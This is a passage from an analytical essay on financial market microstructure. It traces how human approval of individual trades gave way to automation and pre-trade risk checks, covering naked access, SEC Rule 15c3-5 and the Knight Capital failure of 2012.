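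Now suppose that the slow market maker hires a person to approve each new quote. If every trade in the example is for 1,000 shares, investors pay the firm 50 dollars a minute and snipers take 50 dollars. A reviewer at 30 dollars an hour costs 50 cents a minute:

| Dollars per minute | Fast market maker | Slow market maker | Slow market maker with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From investors | +50 | +50 | +50.00 |
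| Lost to snipers | −40 | −50 | −50.00 |
| Spending on speed | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Profit | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

The firm had no profit from which to pay the reviewer, so it loses the whole wage. To break even it needs a slightly wider spread. In cents per share, the reviewer costs 0.05 a minute, so the condition becomes

10 × s/2 = 2 × (3 − s/2) + 0.05

which gives a spread of about 1.008 cents. This is less than 1 per cent wider than before, but a rival without a reviewer can still offer 1 cent and take all the business. Real prices move in fixed steps, so the firm might be able to match its rival's price and still have some margin left. But the reviewed quote would then reach the book later and wait behind the rival's.

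One reviewer is enough here only because the value jumps twice a minute and the firm replaces its quote after each jump. If the firm updated its quote ten times a second, it would need 30 reviewers at 15 dollars a minute, and the spread would have to rise to 1.25 cents. Each review also takes three seconds, and in about one case in ten the value jumps again during that time, so the person approves a quote that is already stale. A program could discard such quotes, but the firm would then have to restart the review.

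Slow quotes are common in practice. In London, firms outside the top six posted the quotes for about 58 per cent of the shares traded in races. This fits the appendix's result, but it doesn't mean that people approved those quotes. The group includes every participant outside the top six, and a firm can lose a race by 50 microseconds and still be fully automated. The figure also doesn't show whether these firms made money overall.

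Snipers physically cannot have a person approve each order, however much they pay. A market maker could have a person approve its quotes if it chose to lose the races and changed its quotes only a few times a minute, but it can't afford to do this while its rivals don't. If every market maker in the example had to employ a reviewer, the spread would settle at 1.008 cents and they would all break even again. Investors who plan to hold shares for years could have someone look at every order today, for a few hundred dollars on a purchase of 10 million.

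## Did the speed race remove human approval, or had it already gone?

No person can approve an order in a race that lasts microseconds, but people may have stopped approving orders before any such race began. If speed was the cause, firms should already have been competing on it when people stopped seeing each order, and people should still see each order in markets where firms don't compete on speed.

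The fullest evidence on both points comes from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh. MacKenzie's *Material Signals* (2018) draws on interviews with 194 market participants, 54 of them high-frequency traders. *A Material Political Economy* (2016) is a history of Automated Trading Desk, an early automated trading firm in South Carolina. For that paper, MacKenzie also checked what people remembered against the firm's old shareholder letters.

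### Automation that New York put off

In the late 1960s, share trading grew so fast that brokers lost track of certificates and payments, and some failed. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC the power to create a national market system. One proposal was a single electronic order book for the whole country, which would have eliminated the specialists on the New York floor. MacKenzie recounts that the SEC's own staff disagreed about the proposal and that the exchanges had enough political influence to block it.

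In 1978 the exchanges adopted a system that sent an order electronically from one floor to a specialist on another, who had two minutes to respond. Lupien, a participant quoted by the SEC Historical Society, said "There's no question we could have done it automated", but that New York did not want to. If Lupien is right, specialists kept their role for more than twenty years after a computer could have taken it over.

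The New York Stock Exchange automated the delivery of orders, and volume was a good reason to do so. In October 1987, orders rose by a larger percentage than in any surge of the 1960s, and Keith and Grody report that the exchange's systems handled the increase. The delivery system removed part of the broker's review when an order still took about half a minute, long before anyone competed over microseconds.

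### Small orders on Nasdaq

Nasdaq opened in 1971 without a trading floor. Dealers showed their prices on a screen and brokers telephoned them to trade, so a person at the dealer's end decided on every trade. This was an expensive way to handle small orders. To save money, Nasdaq introduced the Small Order Execution System (SOES), which automatically traded up to 1,000 shares at the dealer's displayed price. (MacKenzie dates it to 1982, and the SEC Historical Society to 1984.)

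At first, dealers could choose whether to take part in Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders. When prices collapsed in October 1987, many dealers stopped filling these orders, and the telephone system could not keep up with the trading. From 1988 dealers had to take part and honour the prices on their screens, so they no longer decided on each small trade. Nasdaq had begun this change to cut costs, and regulators completed it after the crash.

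Freelance traders in makeshift trading rooms in lower Manhattan soon began watching for dealers who were slow to change a price and trading against their stale quotes. By the mid-1990s there were as many as 2,000 of these traders, whom the dealers called "SOES bandits". A bandit who made 25 cents a share on the largest permitted order earned 250 dollars at the dealer's expense.

This was sniping by hand, and it became possible because dealers had lost the right to refuse a trade. On Nasdaq, therefore, the loss of approval helped to cause a speed race, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

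The rules also made it hard for dealers to defend themselves. A former employee of the National Association of Securities Dealers, which ran Nasdaq, told MacKenzie that the association barred dealers from using software to update their quotes in response to other dealers' quotes, because they could have used it to avoid ever trading. Dealers therefore had to trade automatically at prices they largely had to change by hand.

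In 1995 one of the bandits' brokerages, Datek, set up an electronic market called Island, where its customers could sell what they had bought. Island's matching engine executed an order in less than two milliseconds, while an older electronic market, Instinet, took a couple of seconds. Island was meant for people trading at keyboards, and it was fast because its designer liked efficient code. MacKenzie found nothing in the designer's records to suggest that Island was designed with automated traders in mind.

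Programs soon took advantage of both systems. Staff from Automated Trading Desk sat beside bandits, asked them why they made each trade, and wrote software that followed the same reasoning faster. Speed was therefore one reason to automate the trader's decision in the mid-1990s, but the software competed mostly against people.

### The machine that typed

Thomas Peterffy, who later founded Interactive Brokers, says a program was already trading on Nasdaq without a person in 1987. *'We Built A Robot That Types'* (Kestenbaum, 2015) reports that his engineers cut into a Nasdaq terminal's wiring and connected it to their own computer, which decided what to trade and sent the orders. The terminal produced so many trades that a Nasdaq official came to look. The official told Peterffy that the rules required all orders to go through the keyboard, and gave him a week to comply. The engineers then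 built a machine with rubber fingers that typed the orders.

The story rests on Peterffy's memory. NHPR's *A Father Of High-Speed Trading Thinks We Should Slow Down* (2012) gives an earlier version, but it is by the same reporter, who learned of the story from a book, so it isn't independent confirmation. The story is still plausible, and Nasdaq had at least one other rule against automation, the association's ban on automatic quote updates.

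If the story is true, Peterffy removed the trader's decision on each order more than twenty years before firms paid for a straighter cable from Chicago. He had been using computers to value options since the 1970s, and his first advantage was a better calculation. Automation then let him make more trades than people could type. The keyboard rule did not bring back human approval, because it required a keyboard and Peterffy could operate one without a person.

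Peterffy distinguishes automation from the speed race. He says automation made trading much cheaper for everyone, but that saving three milliseconds on an order has "absolutely no social value".

### Prices in cents

US share prices traditionally moved in eighths of a dollar. The minimum step fell to a sixteenth in 1997 and to one cent by April 2001, when the SEC completed the change under pressure from Congress. David Whitcomb, who co-founded Automated Trading Desk and had campaigned for the change, expected spreads to settle at about 2.5 or 3 cents, but for most heavily traded shares they fell almost immediately to one cent.

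A market maker who bought and sold 1,000 shares earned 250 dollars at the old Nasdaq spread of 25 cents, but only 10 dollars at a spread of one cent. MacKenzie considers this drop the decisive moment in the shift from people to algorithms, because a person could no longer make a living quoting prices by hand.

Smaller steps also gave people more to keep track of, because a share price could now take 100 values within a dollar instead of eight or sixteen. Clark and Ranjan report that decimal prices increased both trading volume and the amount of market data, which strained human traders' ability to absorb it.

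The switch to decimal prices ended human approval of each order for most market makers in these shares. Regulation started the change, and cost and trading volume completed it. Speed was not the reason for the new price step, but computers helped push spreads down to it because automated firms could afford to quote prices that people could not.

Automated Trading Desk could already trade faster than any person, but it suffered too, losing 16 million dollars in 2003, partly because spreads had narrowed and partly because some newer firms probably had faster automated systems.

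### New York's last keystroke

In the 1990s an order could reach a New York specialist's terminal electronically but still have to wait until the specialist pressed "enter". As in a broker's review, a second person approved a particular order, but the purpose was different. One interviewee told MacKenzie that the key gave specialists "a ton of discretion" to delay a trade until a moment that suited them. The delay also hampered automated market makers, who could wait several seconds to learn whether the exchange had cancelled an old quote.

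Software began publishing New York's best prices in 2003, but specialists continued to authorise trades, and the change ended none of the three kinds of human approval. The most likely reason for the change is the volume of quotes, since prices in cents changed more often than a person could easily report.

A rule that the SEC adopted in 2005 had a much larger effect. US exchanges had long been required to avoid trading at a worse price than another exchange was showing. If the better price was on the New York floor, an electronic market had to send the order there and wait up to 30 seconds for a specialist to respond. The new order-protection rule protected only prices that a computer could trade against immediately, so other markets could ignore a quote that needed a person to respond.

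The New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 80 per cent to just over 20 per cent in five years. The exchange bought an electronic rival, Archipelago. In 2006 and 2007 it introduced its "hybrid market", which kept specialists and floor brokers but expanded automatic trading so much that most orders no longer needed a specialist's keystroke.

The immediate causes were regulation and competition, but high-frequency firms had helped to create that competition. They brought trading to the new electronic markets, which designed their systems to suit these firms. Staff from one such firm, Tradebot, set up the exchange BATS in 2005, and an interviewee described quarterly presentations to its board on the speed of the matching engine. When New York opened up, another firm went from no trading there to 200 million shares a day in less than two weeks, according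 to *Why hasn't high-frequency trading swept the board?* (MacKenzie, Hardie and colleagues, 2020).

Speed was therefore plausibly part of the cause in New York. But the new markets also charged less, and an exchange that took ten seconds to fill an order could lose customers to a rival that took one. The SEC wanted more competition between exchanges, and MacKenzie found no evidence that it wrote the rule to help high-frequency traders.

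### Chicago, where speed did replace people

The clearest case that speed removed human approval comes from futures trading. *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015) describes how the Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched the E-Mini, a small electronic contract on the S&P 500 index, in 1997. A larger contract on the same index continued to trade in a pit, where brokers shouted and signalled to one another. Five E-Minis were worth exactly one large contract, so whenever the two prices differed, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one.

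These gaps closed quickly, and the electronic system filled the first order to arrive, so traders at more than a hundred terminals overlooking the pit raced to enter their orders. At least two firms reprogrammed computer-game joysticks because they were quicker than keyboards. Then some firms wrote programs that read the data meant for the screen and generated the keystrokes themselves.

Until then, every plan for an electronic exchange that MacKenzie knows of had assumed that a person would enter the orders. Firms dropped that assumption because people were too slow. Automating gave a firm an advantage only until its rivals did the same, and firms then competed on whose computer was faster. One founder suspected that terminals on the trading floor had a better connection than those in his office, so he took a program to the floor on a floppy disk and ran it while "standing there pretending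 I was pointing and clicking".

Here speed ended the trader's decision on each order, and no change in the price step or order-protection rule explains it. But the same exchange provides evidence against speed as a general explanation. Traders in its busiest pit dealt in Eurodollar futures, whose value depends on interest rates, and the price could stay the same from morning until after lunch. Speed mattered much less there, and its traders stayed in the pit for years after electronic trading became available.

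The traders left the pit because of competition. In 2004 the London futures exchange LIFFE announced plans for an electronic version of the contract, and the Chicago exchange's leaders threatened to close the pit unless at least a quarter of trading moved to the screen. The traders moved faster than the leaders had expected. With electronic trading, customers also might no longer have to pay a broker to carry their orders into the pit. So people disappeared from a market where prices moved quickly and from one where they moved slowly within a few years of each other, for different reasons.

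### Markets with less of a race

Government bonds are as simple and as heavily traded as many shares, yet people still play a large part in trading them. MacKenzie and colleagues interviewed 321 market participants to find out why. Most investors have to trade through a dealer rather than directly with each other. They used to telephone, and many now send an electronic request for quote, which asks a few dealers for a price. Each side knows who the other is, and the investor can choose among the answers or decline them all. A dealer may let software answer, but the procedure leaves time for a person on each side to make the decision.

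The US government bond market is a useful comparison because it has two parts. In one, dealers trade with each other in electronic order books, which began opening to high-frequency firms in the early 2000s. By 2015, eight of the ten largest traders on the leading platform, BrokerTec, were high-frequency firms. BrokerTec originally paused after each deal so that two people could agree to trade a larger amount, but it gradually shortened the pause. In the other part, where dealers trade with investors, there is still almost no high-frequency trading.

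The same bonds trade in both parts, so the difference can't come from how fast news changes their value. MacKenzie and colleagues trace it to who may trade with whom. Firms can compete on speed only where the rules let them reach the same quotes, and dealers have defended the existing arrangement. When one broker began showing investors the prices that dealers charged each other, it lost most of its business overnight. In 2016, Direct Match tried to launch an order book open to everyone, but the bank that was going to process its trades withdrew about a week before the launch.

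Corporate bonds also trade largely by request for quote, and many rarely change hands. People often negotiate a single price for a large block of shares. The interviews do not cover either market, so the evidence is weaker, but it makes sense that people still approve these trades. If a dealer paid 300 dollars an hour spends five minutes on a trade of 10 million dollars, the review costs 25 dollars, or 0.025 basis points. Nobody gains much by answering a few seconds sooner, and a mistake could be very expensive.

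Bond and block trades are therefore consistent with the idea that speed removed people from other markets. But because these trades are few and large, they are equally consistent with the idea that cost and volume did. Separating the two explanations requires a market with many small trades and little competition on speed.

Foreign exchange comes close, because many of its trading systems give a dealer "last look", a short time to refuse a trade at a price the dealer has quoted. Last look protects the dealer from snipers and has made some high-frequency strategies unworkable. MacKenzie roughly estimates that high-frequency firms account for a tenth of trading in currencies for near-immediate delivery, compared with half of trading in US shares.

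Under last look, a dealer can still refuse each trade, but its computer makes the decision. The window is often only five or ten milliseconds, too short for a person to decide. It sometimes lasts a few seconds, long enough for a person to glance at the trade, but the computer still decides. This suggests that extra time alone does not bring people back when there are many trades to check.

Orders from individual investors also suggest that firms had reasons other than the speed race to automate. Automated Trading Desk eventually became a wholesaler, a firm that pays retail brokers to send it their customers' orders and trades against them. Nobody else could reach those orders first, and a former employee told MacKenzie that the firm had hundreds of milliseconds, perhaps a second, to respond. It still automated every step, because with spreads of one cent it could make money only if each trade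 cost almost nothing to handle.

People still review individual orders when there are few of them and each one matters. One broker that Clark and Ranjan interviewed used software to sell a client's holdings automatically if the client's losses became too large. The broker held each of these orders briefly so that its staff could review it and stop it if necessary. Such a sale could ruin a client, and the broker was not competing with anyone to make it first.

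### Removed by the race, or kept out by it

| Change | Main driver | Approval that it ended |
|---|---|---|
| New York's electronic order delivery, from the later 1970s | Volume and cost | Part of the broker's review |
| Peterffy's typing machine, 1987 | Cost and volume | The trader's decision on each order |
| Nasdaq's small-order system, compulsory from 1988 | Cost, then regulation | The dealer's decision on small trades |
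| Programs that traded E-Minis, from about 2000 | Speed | The trader's decision on each order |
| Decimal prices, 2001 | Regulation, then cost and volume | The decisions of most human market makers |
| New York's automated quoting, 2003 | Probably volume | None |
| Order-protection rule and hybrid market, 2005 to 2007 | Regulation and competition from faster exchanges | The specialist's authorisation |

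None of these changes ended the setting of risk limits, which people still do in advance.

Most of the dates better fit the reading that cost and volume had already begun to remove people, often with a regulator's help, and that the speed race made the removal hard to undo. This reading also explains why wholesalers automated orders that nobody was racing to reach. Aldridge gives the same sequence in a survey of market design: electronic order books and algorithms first replaced the floor and the order clerk, and competition over microseconds came afterwards. The alternative reading, that the race itself removed people, is right about the E-Mini and partly right about the New York specialists.

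Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a race. The bandits and the first E-Mini programs competed with people, and half a second was enough to win. Speed did push people out in that contest. The later race, run with microwave towers and custom chips, was between machines, in markets where few people still entered orders by hand.

That later race is a strong reason why a market maker can't add a human check while its rivals do without one. In US shares, the 2005 rule is another obstacle. If an exchange required a person to authorise trades again, its quotes would lose their protection under the rule, even if every trading firm agreed to stop competing on speed.

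## Did the race also weaken the automated checks that replaced people?

By 2010, a high-frequency trader's orders usually reached the exchange without anyone at the broker reading them. If a trading program went wrong, only another program could stop its next order. A pre-trade risk check is an automated test of an order's size, price or credit use before the order reaches the exchange. The check is thousands of times faster than a person, but it still delays the order, so a firm trying to win races had a reason to skip it.

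### What a check does with an order

Suppose a client has a credit limit of $10 million and sends an order to buy 300 shares at $20. The broker's server compares 300 with the largest order it accepts from this client, and $20 with the current quote. It then adds the order's value, $6,000, to everything the client already has outstanding and compares the total with the credit limit. It may also count the client's messages over the past second and look for copies of the same order. If the order passes, the server sends it to the exchange. Otherwise, the server rejects it and tells the client.

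The size and price tests apply to one order at a time, while the credit test uses a running total. In an example from the SEC, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for about 300 shares at about $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order looks ordinary, so the size and price tests would pass them all, and a person reviewing them one by one might well pass them too. A credit limit of $10 million would stop the algorithm after 1,666 orders, in less than two seconds. For this kind of error, a good automated check is better than the human review it replaced.

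Around 2010, the automated checks were slow by the standards of the race. Lee, in *Land of Sponsored Access*, gives an industry average of about 125 microseconds for a typical set of checks, at 5 to 10 microseconds each, which implies 12 to 25 checks per order. Light travels 25 km through glass fibre in 125 microseconds, so the checks delayed a client's orders about as much as moving its server from the exchange's building to an office 25 km away.

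Lee, who worked at the research firm Aite Group, also compared the total delay on three routes to the exchange:

| Route | Typical delay in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Direct market access, through the broker's own systems | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Sponsored access from a co-located server, with checks | 550 to 750 |
| Naked access | 250 to 350 |

Naked access was about 350 microseconds faster than checked access from a co-located server. The checks accounted for just over a third of that difference. The rest probably came from a more direct connection, since unchecked orders do not have to stop at the broker's server.

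Some brokers were much faster than the average. On the day the SEC banned naked access, Lime Brokerage (2010) announced that its server ran all the required checks in less than 10 microseconds. Lime was advertising its own checked-access service, so the figure calls for some caution. If it is right, most of the 125 microseconds came from slow systems, and a broker could have saved that time without dropping any check. But even 10 microseconds is as long as the usual winning margin in the London races.

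### Why clients wanted a broker that checked nothing

If a broker takes 125 microseconds to check each order, its clients lose almost every race to otherwise equally fast rivals whose brokers check nothing. Each client therefore has a reason to leave a broker that checks orders, even if all of them would be happy to keep the checks as long as their rivals did.

The broker has more to lose because it is liable for its clients' orders, but it also depends on those orders for income. One broker that Clark and Ranjan interviewed had lost customers to firms that offered naked access or "light access", meaning fewer checks. Lee adds that checked access often cost the client more, so a careful broker could be both slower and more expensive.

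*Naked access trading practice breeds anxiety*, a Reuters report carried by International Business Times, dates from before the ban. In it, Joseph Mecane, an executive at the New York Stock Exchange's parent company, acknowledged a "speed advantage" in having no risk procedures. He could understand why clients wanted naked access and why brokers wanted to keep providing it, but thought it added risk to the system. High-frequency firms and their brokers were lobbying for oversight after the trade rather than before it, and the brokers worried that they would lose clients if pre-trade checks became stricter.

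Aite Group estimated that naked access, in which orders go to market without a check by the broker, accounted for 9 per cent of US share trading in 2005 and 38 per cent in 2009, according to the Reuters report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *“Naked Access” now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009). In a letter to the SEC, Lime gave a range of 10 to 38 per cent and thought the share of orders was probably much higher than the share of trades. The range is wide because orders under a broker's identifier don't show whether anyone checked them.

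Small firms could also save on fees, as well as gaining speed, by trading under a large broker's identifier, because exchanges gave discounts to members with high volumes. The rise from 9 to 38 per cent therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the race. The broker's loss of customers is more direct evidence, but it comes from only one firm.

According to the Chicago Fed, the futures broker MF Global lost 141.5 million dollars in February 2008, when a rogue trader placed orders outside normal hours from a terminal meant for major customers. MF Global had removed the trading limits from its system to make it faster. The missing limits mattered here, even though the time saved by removing them could hardly have made a difference to a person placing orders.

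### Three layers that relied on one another

Defenders of naked access pointed out that the client usually ran its own checks, within limits agreed with the broker, and that the exchange ran some too. According to Lee, they argued that these checks were enough if the exchange also promptly reported completed trades to the broker. An order sent through naked access could therefore still pass through good checks on the client's own server.

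The client had the strongest reason to leave checks out. Between 2010 and 2012, Chicago Fed staff interviewed more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearing houses and technology suppliers. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reports that most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies than to others, and that they did this to reduce latency. This is the clearest evidence that the race weakened automated checks, because it comes from the firms that made the choice.

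The brokers had a similar choice, and some set fewer limits for clients they considered less risky, which let those clients' orders go through faster. Clark and Ranjan (2011) report in *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* that suppliers of trading technology also told them some brokers might set no limits at all for clients with direct access "in the race to get more business". This is weaker evidence than what the trading firms said about themselves, because the suppliers were describing their customers.

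Other brokers and trading firms relied on the exchange to check their orders. All five exchanges in the study capped the size of an order and the number of messages a firm could send in a given time, although some sold extra message capacity. Only one had credit limits. Only one offered a limit on the position a firm could build up during the day, and that limit was optional. An exchange would therefore have stopped the faulty algorithm the SEC described only if it capped messages at fewer than 1,000 a second.

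Exchanges had a good reason not to cap credit. A firm can buy a share on one exchange and sell it on another, so no single exchange knows how much the firm has at risk. Staff at one exchange asked how they could know whether a firm that had sold a trillion dollars of shares there had bought a trillion elsewhere. A broker is better placed to add up the total, but a firm that uses several brokers can hide part of it from each.

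Some of this weakness had causes other than the race. Staff at one exchange that let market makers set their own limits said that most set them too high to give any protection. A computer takes as long to check an order against a limit of a million shares as against a limit of a thousand, so the high limits saved no time. The firms were more likely trying to keep good orders from being rejected. Lee describes such rejections as a real problem for strategies that place and cancel many orders, because a check that counts every waiting order at full value will often stop a firm that is doing nothing wrong.

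### The rule that ended naked access

The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in January 2010 and adopted it that November. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule requires any broker with access to an exchange to reject orders that would exceed a client's credit limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. It covers the broker's own orders as well as its clients'.

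The SEC gave competition between brokers as one reason for the rule. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, but the SEC said that without a ban they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it. Budish and colleagues describe the same problem among trading firms, none of which can afford to drop out of the speed race alone.

The SEC believed that most brokers already ran most of the checks and would need only small changes. The remaining brokers could still account for a large share of trading, because the clients most likely to care about the delay the checks added were high-frequency firms, which send so many orders.

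The SEC also required brokers to run automated checks before an order reached the market. Reports of completed trades can arrive too late. The SEC (2010) described a case from its original proposal in which a firm trading through Southwest Securities went far beyond its credit limit. The exchange sent alerts during the day, but Southwest's controls did not let it respond in time. The trading continued until the end of the day and contributed to a quarterly loss of $6.3 million.

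A broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial checks. It may buy the software from an independent supplier or use an exchange's system, but it may not rely on software that the client built or controls, because the client would be checking its own orders. This ruled out the arrangement that defenders of naked access had proposed. A client can still run extra checks of its own.

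Some details of the rule are compromises for speed. A check on a client's total exposure would ideally include its orders on every exchange, but that information takes time to arrive, so the SEC lets a broker divide the client's limit among exchanges. A client with a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 on each, and each exchange's check could run without waiting for the others. But the client can't use credit left over on one exchange to trade more on another.

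A broker may also count waiting orders at less than their full value if its models show that few of them are likely to trade. This deals with the false alarms that Lee describes, but it makes the check looser. If a broker counted waiting orders at a tenth of their value, the faulty algorithm could place 100 million dollars of them before it reached a limit of 10 million. That would take about 17 seconds instead of two. (Orders that had already traded would still count in full.)

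### What the rule left to people

Rule 15c3-5 requires people to choose the limits and adjust them when circumstances change, but it did not bring back human approval of each order. Before choosing the limits, they have to look into each client's business, finances and trading patterns. Someone has to review the whole system at least once a year, and the chief executive then has to certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

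The SEC estimated that an average broker would need about 10 hours to set the limits at the start. The yearly review would take a compliance lawyer and a compliance manager 20 hours each, and the chief executive 5 hours. If a broker's clients send a million orders a day, or about 250 million a year, those 45 hours come to less than a thousandth of a second per order. The comparison is a little unfair, because one hour spent choosing a good limit can stop many bad orders, but it shows how completely the law had moved human judgement from individual orders to the limits.

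The rule also requires brokers to ensure that their surveillance staff receive a report as soon as a trade takes place. The staff don't have to check it for manipulation or fraud immediately. They can stop a client whose trading looks wrong, but only after the first trades have happened.

### Who objected, and what happened to trading costs

Nearly everyone who wrote to the SEC supported the aim of the rule, but many disputed its cost. The SEC expected the 1,375 brokers to spend a total of about $114 million at the start and $113 million a year afterwards. Some firms thought a single broker would have to spend $1 million or $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers would need little new equipment. Even if the true cost was several times the SEC's estimate, it would be small compared with the $2.8 billion a year in race profits that Aquilina and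 colleagues' method gives for three US exchange groups.

The delay itself worried smaller trading firms more. One commenter told the SEC that it would make some firms' algorithms useless. *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011) reports that Adam Afshar, who ran an automated trading firm, warned of a two-tier market in which brokers trade fast and their customers trade more slowly. By contrast, Jeffrey Wecker, Lime's chief executive, told the SEC that the rule would level the playing field for everyone (Wecker, 2010).

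The rule took away the advantage that clients with naked access had over clients whose brokers ran checks. But a trading firm that is itself a broker can run the checks on its own equipment, without sending orders through another firm's. One commenter expected some algorithmic firms to register as brokers for this reason. Such a firm sets the limits on its own trading, so the trader and the checker are again the same firm. Knight Capital, which lost $440 million through faulty software in August 2012, was a broker and already subject to the rule.

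The SEC accepted that the rule would probably increase latency, reduce liquidity and make trading more expensive, but judged that safer markets justified these effects. Latency did increase, but the other two predictions seem to have been wrong. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examines the last part of the rule, which took effect in November 2011 and made brokers verify credit and capital limits before sending orders on. The checks slowed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Market makers then lost less to better-timed orders, and investors received the whole benefit through lower trading costs.

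This result is surprising under Budish and colleagues' theory, in which slowing everyone equally changes nothing. But the checks may have slowed some firms more than others. Clients with naked access had been faster than the rest, and the rule took away their lead, much as heavy rain did for firms with microwave links. Another possible reason is that the rule applies to new orders but not to cancellations, which add no risk and need no credit check. If a sniper's order has to wait 10 microseconds and the market maker's cancellation does not, the market maker wins most races between equally fast firms.

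Whichever explanation is right, the check seems to have protected investors in a way the SEC had not planned. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied a single rule change, so other events in late 2011 might account for part of the improvement. But the result weakens the claim that markets need unchecked orders to keep trading cheap.

### Competing to run the checks faster

Once every broker had to run checks, clients could no longer gain by finding one that didn't. After the SEC announced the rule, one broker interviewed by Clark and Ranjan saw an increase in new customers who used to have naked access elsewhere. The broker found that some customers were now looking for other benefits, such as connections to exchanges around the world. Two other brokers said the rule had made no difference to them.

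Clients still cared about the delay, so brokers competed to shorten it, and some advertised how quickly they could check an order. By November 2012, suppliers were putting the checks on FPGAs, the same kind of chip that firms use for fast trading. *Trading Technology Tunes Into Intricacies of Market Access Rule* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that these chips could run the required checks in nanoseconds, with almost no effect on latency, but doesn't give a measured time. If a chip takes 100 nanoseconds, the check delays an order by as much as 20 metres of fibre would, compared with 25 km for the average set of checks two or three years earlier.

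This is the best outcome one could expect from a common minimum. The firms still race, but their engineers work on making the check faster instead of avoiding it. The credit limit in the SEC's example stops the faulty algorithm after 1,666 orders whether each check takes 125 microseconds or 100 nanoseconds. The unplanned benefit to investors probably shrinks, though, because a 100-nanosecond check barely delays a sniper.

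Firms still have an incentive to drop checks. Mosaic's complaint at Eurex concerns 3.2 nanoseconds, and at that scale a firm can gain by removing a single comparison from the chip. An exchange can prevent this by running the checks itself, which delays every order by the same amount. The brokerage firm Wedbush suggested to the SEC that certain filters apply to all orders, so that nobody could gain speed by avoiding them. The SEC lets brokers use an exchange's checks but still holds the broker responsible, partly because the broker takes on the client's financial risk.

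### How tight a limit has to be

Brokers can also compete by choosing looser limits. Rule 15c3-5 requires controls that are "reasonably designed", but the SEC deliberately set no figures, because a limit that suits a pension fund may be useless for a market maker. One broker told Clark and Ranjan that unless regulators specified which checks brokers had to run, trading firms would move to the brokers with the fewest. The broker said this after the SEC had adopted the rule but before it took effect, so the remark is a prediction, as is much of what brokers told the Chicago Fed about the rule. The interviews can't show how often firms kept checks to a minimum afterwards.

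Later enforcement cases suggest that the prediction was partly right. In 2014 the SEC fined Wedbush $2.44 million because most of its market access clients had been trading through platforms that the firm did not directly and exclusively control. Wedbush, which had recommended filters for everyone four years earlier, admitted the violations. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million over limits that were too high to be useful. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, its system accepted single orders of up to 5 million shares.

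The Merrill Lynch limit was more than 60 times a normal day's trading. Comparing the order with a sensible limit would have taken the computer no longer, so speed does not explain why the limit was so high. The common minimum ensured that there was a check, but someone at the firm still had to choose a useful limit.

The European Union has been more specific. Its main securities trading law, MiFID II, has since January 2018 banned brokers from giving clients direct electronic access without controls. The law's technical standards require firms using trading algorithms to apply a price range and maximum limits on value, number of shares or contracts, and number of messages before an order goes out. As in America, the broker must control the limits on its clients' orders, and the EU does not set the figures.

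The EU rules also give people two tasks that come closer to approving orders. After an algorithm has repeated the same strategy a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. If a firm wants to send an order that its own check has blocked, risk managers must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. This second procedure is strictly human approval of a particular order, but firms may use it only in exceptional cases, and an order that waits for it is too slow to compete on speed.

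In January 2024 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, began a joint review with national regulators of how firms use automated checks on orders. Four months later, British regulators, who had kept similar rules after Brexit, fined Citigroup's London trading business 61.6 million pounds over failings in its trading controls. Among other failings, the system had let a trader dismiss warnings about an order that was far too large without reading them all. The trader had the chance to stop the order, and the missing safeguard was an automatic limit that he could not override.

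The United States still bans naked access. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposes to repeal a related rule, the order-protection rule of 2005, which made quotes needing a human response unattractive. The proposal would also amend Rule 15c3-5, but only as one of several conforming changes, probably to an exception for brokers that route orders between exchanges to comply with the 2005 rule. If the SEC goes ahead, no exchange's quotes would be protected, so an exchange would no longer lose protection by having a person authorise trades. Brokers would still have to run their automated checks before any order reached that person.

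## What went wrong without human approval, and would it have helped?

In March 2012, the chief executive of Knight Capital, a large US market maker and broker, signed the yearly certificate that Rule 15c3-5 requires. On 1 August, the firm's software traded 397 million shares by mistake in 45 minutes. Early reports put the loss at $440 million, but the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts it at more than $460 million.

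Nobody at Knight saw the individual orders before they reached the market. Whether a person could have prevented the loss depends on what that person would have seen, and when.

### One server out of eight

Knight's order router, SMARS, split a customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. It had to stop sending child orders once they added up to the parent order. Power Peg, an old function in the router, had done this by counting the shares already traded. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

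In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth, and no colleague checked the work.

When the programme opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending child orders for customer orders it had already filled. While the system was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg too. In all, the old function turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

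Staff could have found the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent 97 e-mails naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

A person reviewing the 212 customer orders would have been right to approve them all, because nothing was wrong with them. The fault came later, so a reviewer would have had to check the orders going from the router to the exchanges. The average trade was for about 100 shares, which looks harmless, but a single reviewer would soon have noticed the same order being sent repeatedly.

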